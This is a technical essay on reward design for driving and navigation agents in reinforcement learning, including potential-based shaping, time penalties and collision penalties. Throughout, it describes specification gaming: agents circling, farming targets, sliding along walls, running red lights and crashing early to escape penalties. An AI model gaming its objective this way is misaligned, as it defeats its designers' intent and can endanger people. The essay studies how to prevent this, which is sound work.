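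*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) describes a system in which AI models design rewards for driving. One sample analysis recommends 80 to 100 for arrival and 0.01 to 0.05 per step for progress, in proportion to the distance covered. Suppose a programmer took "distance covered" literally and rewarded movement in any direction, at 0.05 per step. Whether an arrival reward of 80 would then stop the car from circling depends on the discount factor. Circling forever is worth 5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 at 0.999, both less than 80. At 0.9999 it is worth 500, so the car would do better by circling.

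The agent also has to reach the goal at least once before the arrival reward can influence its behaviour. Until then, a loop may be the best behaviour it has found, and the more consistently it repeats the loop, the less likely it is to reach the goal by chance.

A large arrival reward also encourages the car to run the red light unless the collision penalty grows with it. When these were the only two terms in the reward, the penalty had to be about 1.85 times the arrival reward to make waiting better than running the light. An arrival reward of 900, chosen to stop the car from hovering, would therefore need a collision penalty of about 1,665.

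### The bicycle, the boat and the spinning car

The best-known early case involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

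Later accounts sometimes change where the bicycle circles. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of exploits, has it circling the goal. That would be the better place for an agent that knows its distance from the goal, since riding there earns reward at every step. But *PEGASUS* (2013), which describes another attempt at the same task, notes that the 1998 training did not give the agent this distance, so a loop at the start would have looked the same to it as a loop near the goal.

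OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the agent's reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

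*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which was supposed to guide the boat towards finishing but changed the best policy. This fairly describes the targets' purpose, but OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing that the targets supplemented. The designers would have had to add an arrival reward before they could raise it.

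Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed differently or the course had had no lagoon. Rewarding a player for items along a path is reasonable if the items do not reappear. The same paper describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units.

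People often tell a third story, about a self-driving car that earned reward for speed and learned to spin in circles. It is plausible, since circling at speed would earn that reward, but the story usually comes without details of the reward or the training. In a better documented but less extreme case, Kelcey (2016), in *learning to do laps with reinforcement learning and neural nets*, gave a simulated robot +1 for moving forward, −1 for driving into a wall and 0 for turning. One version never turned left and relied on 180-degree turns. Kelcey notes that the reward counted any movement, so the robot lost little by going back the way it had come.

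To check whether behaviour like this is an exploit, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of the observed drive with that of the same drive changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Kelcey's counts allow a rough version of this test. The robot that only turned right earned about 0.55 points per action, while a later version, trained with a more stable method, turned both ways about equally and earned about 0.75. The reward allowed the turning back but did not favour it. The first robot had got stuck in a poor policy, and better training fixed this without any change to the reward.

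Speed is a more sensible reward where the car has no room to circle. *MicroRacer* (2022), a teaching environment, rewards only speed on a bounded track and ends the episode with a penalty if the car leaves the track or goes too slowly. The aim is to cover as much of the track as possible, so speed is close to what the designers want.

Agents can also exploit a reward for the average speed of all traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulation of a motorway and its on-ramp in which some cars followed a model of human driving and a trained agent controlled the others. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, but the intended aim was a short average commute. The agent stopped its car on the ramp and left it there, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramp never completed their journeys.

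Circling seems rare in published driving research. Knox and colleagues found no blatant case in the 19 papers they reviewed. They suspect that designers catch it during development and adjust the reward until it stops. All eight teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error. The lack of reported cases therefore doesn't show that the first drafts of these rewards were sound.

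### Charging for steps away

The most direct fix for going back and forth is to subtract as much for a step away as the agent earns for a step closer. In the ten-block trip, stepping back and then forward earns −0.99 + 0.98 = −0.01, while driving on earns 0.99 even with no arrival reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a closely related reward, which also adjusts for discounting, never changes which policies are best. In the abstract, they trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lack this form.

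This kind of signed reward is now common. In the *Goal* task of Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test environments, the reward is the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, multiplied by a constant, so moving away gives a negative reward. *RVN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, also rewards the difference in distance, but subtracts 0.01 per step and 0.1 for a collision, and adds 1 for arrival. It describes this reward, apart from the collision term, as common for this kind of task. A robot that drives a 100-step loop back to its starting point gains nothing overall from the distance term and loses 1 point in step penalties, which is as much as it would earn for arriving.

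The bicycle task offers some evidence that the change helps. *PEGASUS* used a shaping reward that was positive for moving toward the goal and negative for moving away, and tested ten trained policies on 50 rides each to a goal one kilometre away. Each policy's median ride was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres, and no ride was longer than about 1.07. According to *PEGASUS*, the 1998 policies typically rode about 7 kilometres, and their best single trial was 1.7. But *PEGASUS* also used a different learning algorithm, so the signed reward may account for only part of the improvement.

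A signed reward can still leave open whether the agent drives forward or in reverse. In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-training software Isaac Lab, small wheeled robots receive a command to drive in some direction. One version of the reward multiplies forward speed by alignment, which is 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction and −1 when it faces the opposite way. The robots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. This moved them in the commanded direction and earned a positive reward, because speed and alignment were both negative.

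The tutorial fixes this by multiplying speed by the exponential of alignment instead, which is always positive. The robots then turned round and drove forwards. However, a robot driving forwards in the opposite direction to the command now earns about 0.37 times its speed, whereas the previous version penalized it. Averaged over a full circle, the new reward is about 1.27 times the speed, compared with 2.72 for driving straight in the commanded direction. Circling is therefore a poor choice in this task, where the command has no end point. If the same formula guided a robot to a goal that ended the episode, circling could again be the better choice.

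Extra reward terms can bring back the incentive to hover, even alongside a signed distance reward. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) has to reach a place from which it can see a target. It gains reward for moving towards the best viewpoint and loses reward for moving away, but it also receives a reward at each step for how well it faces the target. A robot could keep collecting this facing reward by standing still and facing the target. The designers scale the facing reward down when it is positive, to keep the robot from concentrating on it and neglecting to navigate without collisions.

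Standing still earns nothing from a signed distance reward, so it isn't an exploit by itself. It can become the best choice when the reward also penalizes collisions, which is one reason some trained cars wait at green lights.

### Paying for each gain only once

A designer can reward the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been so far in the episode, instead of penalizing steps away from the goal. If b is the smallest distance so far, a step that ends at distance d earns b − d when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The car in the ten-block trip then earns nothing for covering the same ground again, so it can earn at most 10 from progress.

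The agent needs to know b, because the same step from the same place now earns 1 on the first pass and 0 on the second. If the state leaves out b, the reward looks random to the agent. This rule doesn't directly penalize wandering, which only delays the car's future rewards and so lowers their discounted value.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) tests a similar idea. The agent had to expose hazards around a mobile robot by creating risky situations, and it was originally scored on the sum of its rewards over all steps. It learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly without causing a collision. The researchers first ended the episode if the agent stayed in the robot's laser-scanner zone too long, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then replaced the sum with the highest reward of any single step. They found no further exploits in those test runs,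 and the agent caused more collisions, and more varied ones, in less computing time.

Rewarding the highest value reached is closely related to rewarding each new record, since these improvements add up to the final best minus the starting value. The result is therefore encouraging for closest-approach rewards, although a tester looking for one dangerous moment has a simpler aim than a car that must complete a whole journey.

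The same principle applies to checkpoints along a route. If each target in CoastRunners had counted only once, the boat could have earned the reward for at most three targets in the lagoon. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Klassen notes that Ng and colleagues enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had already collected, for the same reason that the car's state must include b.

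Checkpoint rewards still don't depend on how the agent gets from one checkpoint to the next. Sisask and colleagues' cars earned their waypoint rewards whether they waited at a stop line or drove around the end of it. Placing checkpoints closer together gives the car more guidance but commits it to the designer's route. If the gaps are wide, the agent must again search for a rare reward.

### Straight-line and road distance

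All these fixes depend on how the program measures distance. Suppose the car is in a dead end one block from its goal, with a fence in between. To get around the fence, it has to drive back 20 blocks and then forward 21 on a parallel road. Ignoring the short crossing between the roads, the car's straight-line distance from the goal rises from 1 block to 21, then falls to 0.

With a signed reward, the detour earns −1 on each of 20 steps and then +1 on each of 21, a net gain of 1 before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is −2.6, because the penalties come first and are discounted less. Staying in the dead end earns 0, so the detour is better only if the arrival reward exceeds about 4.

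An arrival reward of 4 is easy to provide but harder to learn from, because the agent has to take 20 steps in a row that each lower its return before it finds that the route is worth taking. The same problem stopped Pasumarti and colleagues' drones, which were trained with a progress reward, on the tracks with obstacles.

Rewarding only new closest approaches removes the 20 penalties, but it gives no guidance either. After the dead end, the car must drive 40 blocks without reward before the last block brings it closer to the goal than it has been before. A car that had avoided the dead end would have earned its rewards more gradually on the parallel road, so the first wrong turn also makes the reward less useful as guidance for the rest of the trip.

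Measuring distance along the road solves this problem. In the dead end, the car is 41 blocks from its goal by road, so it earns 1 for the first block it drives back, and it would have lost reward by driving in. *RVN-Bench* uses the indoor equivalent, the length of the shortest path around obstacles, while the inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* uses straight-line distance to its viewpoint.

The program needs a map to compute road distance, but only during training. A simulator already has one, and the trained agent doesn't need the distance to drive. Mistakes in the map also distort the reward. If the program doesn't account for a one-way street or a closed road, it will penalize the car for taking the legal detour.

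Even a reward based on the correct road distance doesn't account for the red light. Suppose the car in the ten-block trip receives only a reward of 1 for each block of progress by road. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted return is 9.20 if it waits at the light and 9.37 on average if it runs the light, even with the 2% chance of a crash.

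## Distance rewards that leave the best route unchanged

The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers a whole family of added rewards, not only those based on distance. The designer gives each state s a score, its potential Φ(s), which in navigation is usually higher nearer the goal. When a step takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the reward that states the task. Adding F leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. This holds for any potential, even a misleading one, as long as every state that ends the episode has potential zero.

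Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice, but one who knows it well has more freedom. In the ten-block trip, for example, finishing is still the best policy under a reward for steps closer with no penalty for steps away, if the arrival reward is above about 49. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that other added rewards can be safe if the designer fits them to the environment's transition probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

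### Why the extra rewards cancel

The first half of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Let Φₙ be the potential after step n. The extra reward at step n is γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁, and discounting multiplies it by γⁿ. The first two steps contribute

γ(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ²(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ³Φ₂ − γΦ₀.

Φ₁ has dropped out, because the first step adds γ²Φ₁ and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so a trip of N steps earns a total of

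γᴺ⁺¹Φ(end) − γΦ(start).

If the final state has potential zero, only −γΦ(start) remains, and the agent cannot influence that because the start comes before its first action. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too. In an endless episode, γᴺ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero, so the same result holds if the potentials are bounded.

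If Φ is −d, where d is the distance to the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99, a car one block from home earns an extra reward of 1 for driving on, or 0.990 after discounting. If the car first steps back and then forward again, it earns −0.98 and 1.01, or −0.970 and 0.990 after discounting. This detour gains 0.020, but it delays the finish by two steps, which lowers the reward for the last block from 0.990 to 0.970 and cancels the gain. Driving back and forth forever also earns 0.990 in total, as does parking, which earns 0.01 per step before discounting. All these choices tie, so an arrival reward of any size makes finishing the best choice.

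Because the shaping rewards cancel, they also can't correct a task reward that favours bad behaviour. Over the ten-block trip, this shaping adds 9.9 to the return whether the car waits at the red light, runs it or crashes there. With an arrival reward of 100, waiting now returns 95.0 and running the light returns 98.5 on average, so running it is still better by 3.48, as it was without shaping. If the shaping works as intended, the car learns to run the light earlier in training. Shaping would not have helped the boat in CoastRunners either, because the game score that OpenAI used as the task reward already favoured the lagoon.

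### Paying the plain decrease in distance

Many navigation systems leave the discount factor out of the shaping term and reward the plain decrease in distance, d − d′, where d′ is the distance after the step. A small rearrangement shows what this changes:

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′.

The first bracket is exact shaping with Φ = −d. The second term is a penalty at every step, equal to 1% of the remaining distance when γ is 0.99. At the red light, five blocks from the goal, the penalty is 0.05 per step. Like any time penalty, it encourages the car to hurry. Because it is larger farther from the goal, it also encourages the car to cover as much of the distance as possible early on.

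This can change the best route. Suppose the car has two ten-block routes to the goal, each with one light. On the first route, it waits 6 steps at a light after the first block. On the second, the light is one block before the goal. If the only reward is the plain decrease in distance, the car does better on the second route even if it waits 79 steps there. With an arrival reward of 100, the second route is better only if the wait is at most 6 steps, the same as on the first. The distortion is therefore severe without an arrival reward and minor when that reward is large compared with the total distance.

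Designers have a practical reason to accept it. Suppose the potential is minus the distance in metres and the car is 500 metres away. Under exact shaping, the car earns 5.00 for standing still, 5.99 for driving a metre closer and 4.01 for reversing a metre. Reversing still leaves the car worse off in the long run, but an agent early in training that relies mainly on immediate rewards gets a positive reward for all three actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that any continuous potential has some version of this problem: small moves in the wrong direction earn a positive reward when the potential is negative, and small improvements earn a negative reward when it is positive.

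In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found that the exact form made training unstable when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. They set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept it at 0.99 elsewhere, which made training much faster and more stable. They acknowledge that this change gives up the exact guarantee.

### Crashes and other endings

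The proof needs the last potential to be zero because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but once the shaping reward is added, it earns 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

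Crashes can cause the same error. Suppose the potential in the ten-block trip is 10 − d, the only task reward is a penalty of 5 for a crash, and the programmer forgets to set the potential to zero when a crash ends the episode. A car that drives nine blocks and then crashes gains 9 points from shaping and loses 5, for a total of 4 before discounting. A car that never leaves the start gets 0, so crashing scores higher than staying put, although it scores lower under the task reward alone. Setting the crash's potential to zero subtracts the 9 points on the last step and restores the original order.

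With Φ = −d, the correct rule gives a car that crashes five blocks from the goal an extra reward of 5, because its potential rises from −5 to 0. Driving one block closer earns only 1.04. The crash still has no long-run advantage, because the car gives up the shaping rewards it would have earned on the remaining blocks. If the shaping reward is instead the plain decrease in distance, the car earns nothing for the crash step and still gives up the rewards for its remaining progress, which has the effect of an extra collision penalty.

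An agent early in training may well act on the immediate reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava that the agent could cross only through a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with this potential, against 23% without shaping. A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles raised the figure only to 29%. When the agent saw a smaller part of the grid, the figures were 58% with the straight-line potential, 19% without shaping and 43% with the shortest-path potential. Each of these deaths used some computing time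 in the simulator but would have been a crash for a real robot.

Adding a constant to the potential can turn the reward for crashing into a penalty. With a potential of 10 − d, a crash five blocks from the goal earns −5. However, the last step into the goal then earns −9, so the arrival reward has to exceed 9 for that step to earn a positive total.

Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is right if the learning algorithm treats the timeout as a true ending. If the algorithm estimates the reward still to come, its estimate already accounts for the last state's potential, so that potential should stay unchanged. Müller and Kudenko followed the zero rule in a grid task with a penalty of 1 per step, using large negative potentials. Timing out then earned a large positive shaping reward, and some agents got stuck returning to the place where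 an earlier episode had timed out.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that this kind of shaping is equivalent to changing a Q-learning program's starting estimates. The paper compared two programs that learn from the same trips. The first receives the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that the two programs make identical corrections to their estimates throughout training.

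Each correction is proportional to an error: the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. If Q(s) is the first program's estimate for the action it took and max Q(s′) is its best estimate for the next state, its error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s).

The second program has no shaping reward, but each of its estimates is higher by the potential, so its error is

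r + γ[max Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s) + Φ(s)].

These expressions are the same, so the two programs' estimates for a state still differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in that state, both programs rank the actions identically. They also choose identically under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates, as nearly all rules in use do.

Shaping is equivalent to giving the agent an initial guess about how good each place is. This makes the theorem less surprising, because enough experience should correct any initial guess. The ideal potential for each state is therefore the best return still obtainable from it, counting the next reward in full. With that potential, the best action earns a combined reward of zero and every worse action earns less. Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this potential in a grid world where a move went in the intended direction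 with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps remained, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

A bad guess can slow learning, though. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates start too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's other starting values. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. It quickly became reliable at finding good routes when its estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps.

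If an agent keeps its estimates in a table, a programmer can use the potentials as the starting estimates and skip the shaping reward. This is harder with a neural network, whose initial outputs depend on random weights, so shaping remains useful there. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential to compensate for the starting estimates and for any fixed reward per step. The designer can also revise the potential during training without changing the best policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this to keep improving its potential as the agent learns.

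### Indoor navigation since DD-PPO

The best-known use of a distance reward in indoor navigation is probably that of Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a given point in a building it had never seen. The robot could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the target. At each step it earned

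(d − d′) − 0.01,

where d is the length of the shortest path to the target in metres. At the end of a successful trip it also earned 2.5 times the length of the shortest route divided by the length of its own route. A perfect route therefore earned a bonus of 2.5, and one 25% longer earned 2.

A forward step along the shortest path earns 0.24, a step directly away from the target earns −0.26, and a turn earns −0.01. This robot can't reverse, so to take one step forward and one step back, then face the target again, it has to turn around twice, which takes 36 turn actions. Each such round trip loses 0.38 before discounting. Rewarding the plain decrease in distance also includes the hidden penalty, which is often larger than the explicit step penalty at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Ten metres from the target, the hidden penalty is 0.10 per step, ten times the explicit one.

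After 2.5 billion training steps, one version of the robot reached the target in 99.9% of validation episodes, and its routes were close to the shortest possible. The reward alone doesn't explain this result, because this version also had a depth camera and a sensor that gave its position relative to the target. A robot with only a colour camera did far worse after the same number of steps, with an average route score of 0.15 out of 1. Wijmans and colleagues also didn't compare different rewards.

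Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, offers a partial comparison on the same kind of task, with a fixed success reward of 2.5 and a step penalty of 0.0001. The robot reached about 97% of new targets in the buildings where it had trained when the reward included the change in distance, but failed completely when Song removed that term. Song trained in only four buildings, so an arrival reward might still work with far more practice.

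Researchers still use much the same formula. *Wanderland* (2025), a simulator for indoor and outdoor navigation, combines the decrease in shortest-path distance with a success bonus, a step penalty and a penalty for unsafe endings. *VLD* (2025) also rewards the plain decrease in distance, but its step penalty shrinks as the robot turns to face the goal. The penalty can shrink to zero but never becomes a reward, so a robot that stands still facing the goal earns nothing.

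*ADAPT* (2026) measures distance by the number of actions the robot still needs, rather than by the length of the shortest path. Path length depends on where the robot is but not on which way it faces. If the DD-PPO robot starts with its back to the route, it has to make 18 turns before it can receive any positive reward, and each turn lowers its reward by 0.01. Under *ADAPT*, a useful turn counts as progress just as a forward step does. The step penalty and the success reward stay the same.

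### How much shaping helps in practice

The theorem is about the best policies, and training may stop long before the agent finds one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference across 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Their agents had to cross either the line of lava or a wall with a single gap, and could see only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of the grid. The table gives the success rate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs per setting.

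| Added reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 76% | 71% |
| Exact shaping, straight-line distance | 97% | 93% | 61% | 71% |
| Exact shaping, shortest path | 98% | 68% | 93% | 89% |
| Steps closer only, straight-line distance | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

Twenty agents received a bonus for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away, and none learned the task. They moved in loops, as the shuttle calculation predicts. The exact form used the same measure of distance and avoided this failure, but agents learned no faster with it than without shaping. Shortest-path shaping sped up learning on the lava task, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. With the wall and the wider view, agents already learned well without shaping.

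The 68% is harder to explain, and its cause is still unknown. Three of the ten agents in that group never learned, and in those runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Exact shaping with a negative potential gives a small reward for standing still, which looked like the cause. But two of ten agents still never learned when Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential, which turned that reward into a penalty.

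Shaping of this kind can also make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents that must obey safety rules while they learn, tested an automated version in a grid world. With this shaping, the paper's own algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, and a second algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. A different form of shaping, based on cycles, improved both algorithms, so the problem was the particular shaping reward rather than the task.

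The humanoid benchmark suggests a different benefit, which is less sensitivity to how the reward terms are weighted. Jeon and colleagues tested two versions of three common reward terms, for an upright body, a target height and tidy leg positions. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for meeting these aims, while the potential-based version rewarded only improvement. Over ten runs each, both versions performed similarly, and the potential-based one learned only slightly faster. But its results varied about half as much from run to run, and its performance held up much better when the researchers changed the weights to between a tenth and ten times their tuned values. With high weights, robots trained on the direct version tended to sacrifice running to satisfy the extra terms. Many driving rewards are also sums of terms with hand-tuned weights, so this tolerance could be worth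 more to their designers than a small gain in speed, although the comparison did not test driving.

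## Time penalties, running signals and ending the trip early

A time penalty gives the agent a reason to take a short route and avoid loitering. Without discounting, a car that receives only a reward of 100 on arrival gets the same return whether the trip takes 16 steps or 1,600. With a penalty of 1 per step, each step added by a detour or pause lowers the return by 1.

The penalty can also stop agents from exploiting progress rewards. The robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation* (2023) earns 1 for each step that brings it closer to its goal and another 1 for each step that turns it towards the goal, and it loses nothing for moving or turning away. Its designers subtract 2 at every step to stop it from collecting these rewards by oscillating near the goal. A step that doesn't reach the goal then earns at most 0, so going back and forth always loses points.

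Shorter routes can also pass too close to obstacles. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. When the reward penalized only steps and collisions, the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars. When Hao made the pillars wider than in training, the share of trips that succeeded without a collision fell below 10% at the largest size. An extra penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of the pillars raised the clearance to 47.9 millimetres and kept that share above 88%, though it made the path about 19% longer. Without the extra penalty, making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

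Time penalties have two bigger problems on the road. They apply to lawful waiting as much as to loitering, and an agent may be able to stop them without arriving.

### The price of a red light

Suppose the only reward in the ten-block trip is −1 per step, without discounting. If the car waits at the light, its return is −16. If it runs the light, it arrives at step 10 in 98% of trips and crashes at step 6 in the other 2%, so its average return is

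0.98 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−6) = −9.92.

The crashes slightly improve this average because they stop the penalties four steps early. Running the light is better than waiting by 6.08, so a fine for crossing on red has to exceed 6.08 to make the car wait.

If the designer penalizes only crashes, the car incurs the penalty in 2% of the trips in which it runs the light, so the crash penalty has to exceed 6.08 / 0.02 = 304. An arrival reward counts towards this total because the car loses it in a crash. With an arrival reward of 100, the crash penalty has to exceed 204.

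Both thresholds change from one junction to the next:

| Red light lasts | Fine needed (2% crash risk) | Crash penalty needed, 2% crash risk | Crash penalty needed, 0.1% crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3.08 | 154 | 3,004 |
| 6 steps | 6.08 | 304 | 6,004 |
| 30 steps | 30.08 | 1,504 | 30,004 |

A fixed fine therefore deters the car at some lights but not at others, because the time saved by running a light depends on how long it stays red. With a fine of 10, a car that can predict the change waits if the light has up to 9 steps of red left and runs it if there are 10 or more. A crash penalty has the further weakness that it deters the car least at quiet junctions, such as an empty crossroads at night.

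The length of a step matters here too. If the agent makes ten decisions per second and loses 1 point each time, it loses 300 points waiting at a 30-second light, so the fine for running the light has to be larger than that. Discounting limits the fine needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fine of about 95 points is enough in the ten-block trip, however long the light stays red. But with that fine, the car would also wait forever at a broken signal stuck on red.

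Abouelazm and colleagues found driving rewards that penalize a speed of zero. This penalty applies when a car stops at a red light but not when it drives through. Delavari and colleagues found 11 CARLA papers with a rule that ends the episode when the car stands still for too long. Such a rule could also cut short a lawful trip if a light stayed red longer than the limit.

### Signal violations in trained cars

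The best documented case is still that of Sisask and colleagues, whose cars sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving round the end of the stop line. The penalty seems to have been large enough to make waiting the better choice for a car that could not avoid it. It was 1 in the tests, while the cars earned 0.25 per waypoint, or about 0.05 per second of driving. The lights in training stayed red for at most 10 seconds, so a car that waited lost at most about 0.5 in reward. A larger penalty would not have helped, because the cars that drove round the line did not incur it.

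Sisask and colleagues did not penalize these cars for crossing a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

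A separate test staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line, first with the stop lines visible to the cars and then with them hidden. Which car yielded changed in only one encounter. The cars were responding to each other and not to the line, as expected when the reward penalizes collisions but not running the stop line.

Neither result shows the effect of a time penalty, because these cars had none. Rewards for waypoints and for continuing to move gave them an incentive to hurry. The claim that a fixed penalty per step makes a car run lights is still derived from reasoning rather than shown by these results.

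### Sliding along walls

Indoor navigation agents also learned to save steps by sliding along walls in simulation. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine agents on a real robot in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of that laboratory in Habitat, a widely used simulator. In Habitat, a robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and the agents learned to use this to cut corners. The simulator measured each step as a straight line between the robot's old and new positions, so some routes came out shorter than the shortest possible one. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop at the first contact.

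The simulator's physics allowed this exploit, and agents learned it because the objective favoured short routes. The exploit also made simulated results a poor predictor of which agents would work in reality. Across the nine agents, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the real robot was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 when Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off for the simulated tests.

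They write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their figures are less dramatic. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 for reaching the goal by an efficient route. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the three agents trained with sliding scored 0.56 to 0.66 with sliding on and 0.32 to 0.36 with it off. On the real robot, these three averaged 0.61, as high as the better of the two groups trained without sliding. The groups also differed in how much random error their simulated motors had, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

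Habitat still allowed sliding by default in 2025. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained robots to find the place shown in a photograph, with a reward that included a penalty of 0.01 per step. One recent network design succeeded in 83.6% of trips when trained and tested with sliding on, but in only 31.7% with sliding off. The success rate of a larger network, first trained to compare camera positions, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. Part of the drop is probably because the task is harder without sliding, since a robot that can't slide often gets stuck against a wall and has to turn to free itself.

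### Crashing to stop the penalties

Suppose the car in the ten-block trip can crash at step 1, which ends the episode. Without a crash penalty, crashing returns −1 and the lawful trip returns −16, so the penalty must exceed 15 for the lawful trip to have the higher return. If the light stayed red for 30 steps instead of 6, the penalty would have to exceed 39.

The car can also run the light, so a designer who relies on the collision penalty alone gets different behaviour at different sizes:

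| Collision penalty | Best choice for the car |
|---|---|
| Below about 9.1 | Crash at step 1 |
| Between about 9.1 and 304 | Run the light |
| Above 304 | Wait at the light |

If something else, such as a high fine, keeps the car from running the light, crashing at step 1 is the best choice until the collision penalty exceeds 15. Strict enforcement makes the rest of the trip longer, so the collision penalty needed to prevent an early crash rises from about 9.1 to 15.

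*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealized agents also seek an early end when their rewards are negative. Under several published driving and traffic rewards, failure would be worthwhile in some situations. The examples below are calculations from the published reward values, not observed behaviour.

- Abouelazm and colleagues, citing an example from Knox and colleagues, describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. If waiting costs enough, the car does better by driving into the obstacle.
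- *reward redesign*, a web page about one traffic-simulation project, describes a reward of about −0.5 per step with a collision penalty of only 1. In an episode of 5,000 steps, crashing at step 100 avoids about 2,400 points of penalties.
- In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a crash costs 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, while running out of time costs 10. Considering only these two terms, a car about to run out of time would do better to hit something at any speed below 9 metres per second, or about 32 km/h.
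- In *SceneFactory* (2026), a crash costs 10 and sets all later per-step rewards to zero. A car loses 0.05 for each step it stands idle, so 200 idle steps cost as much as a crash.

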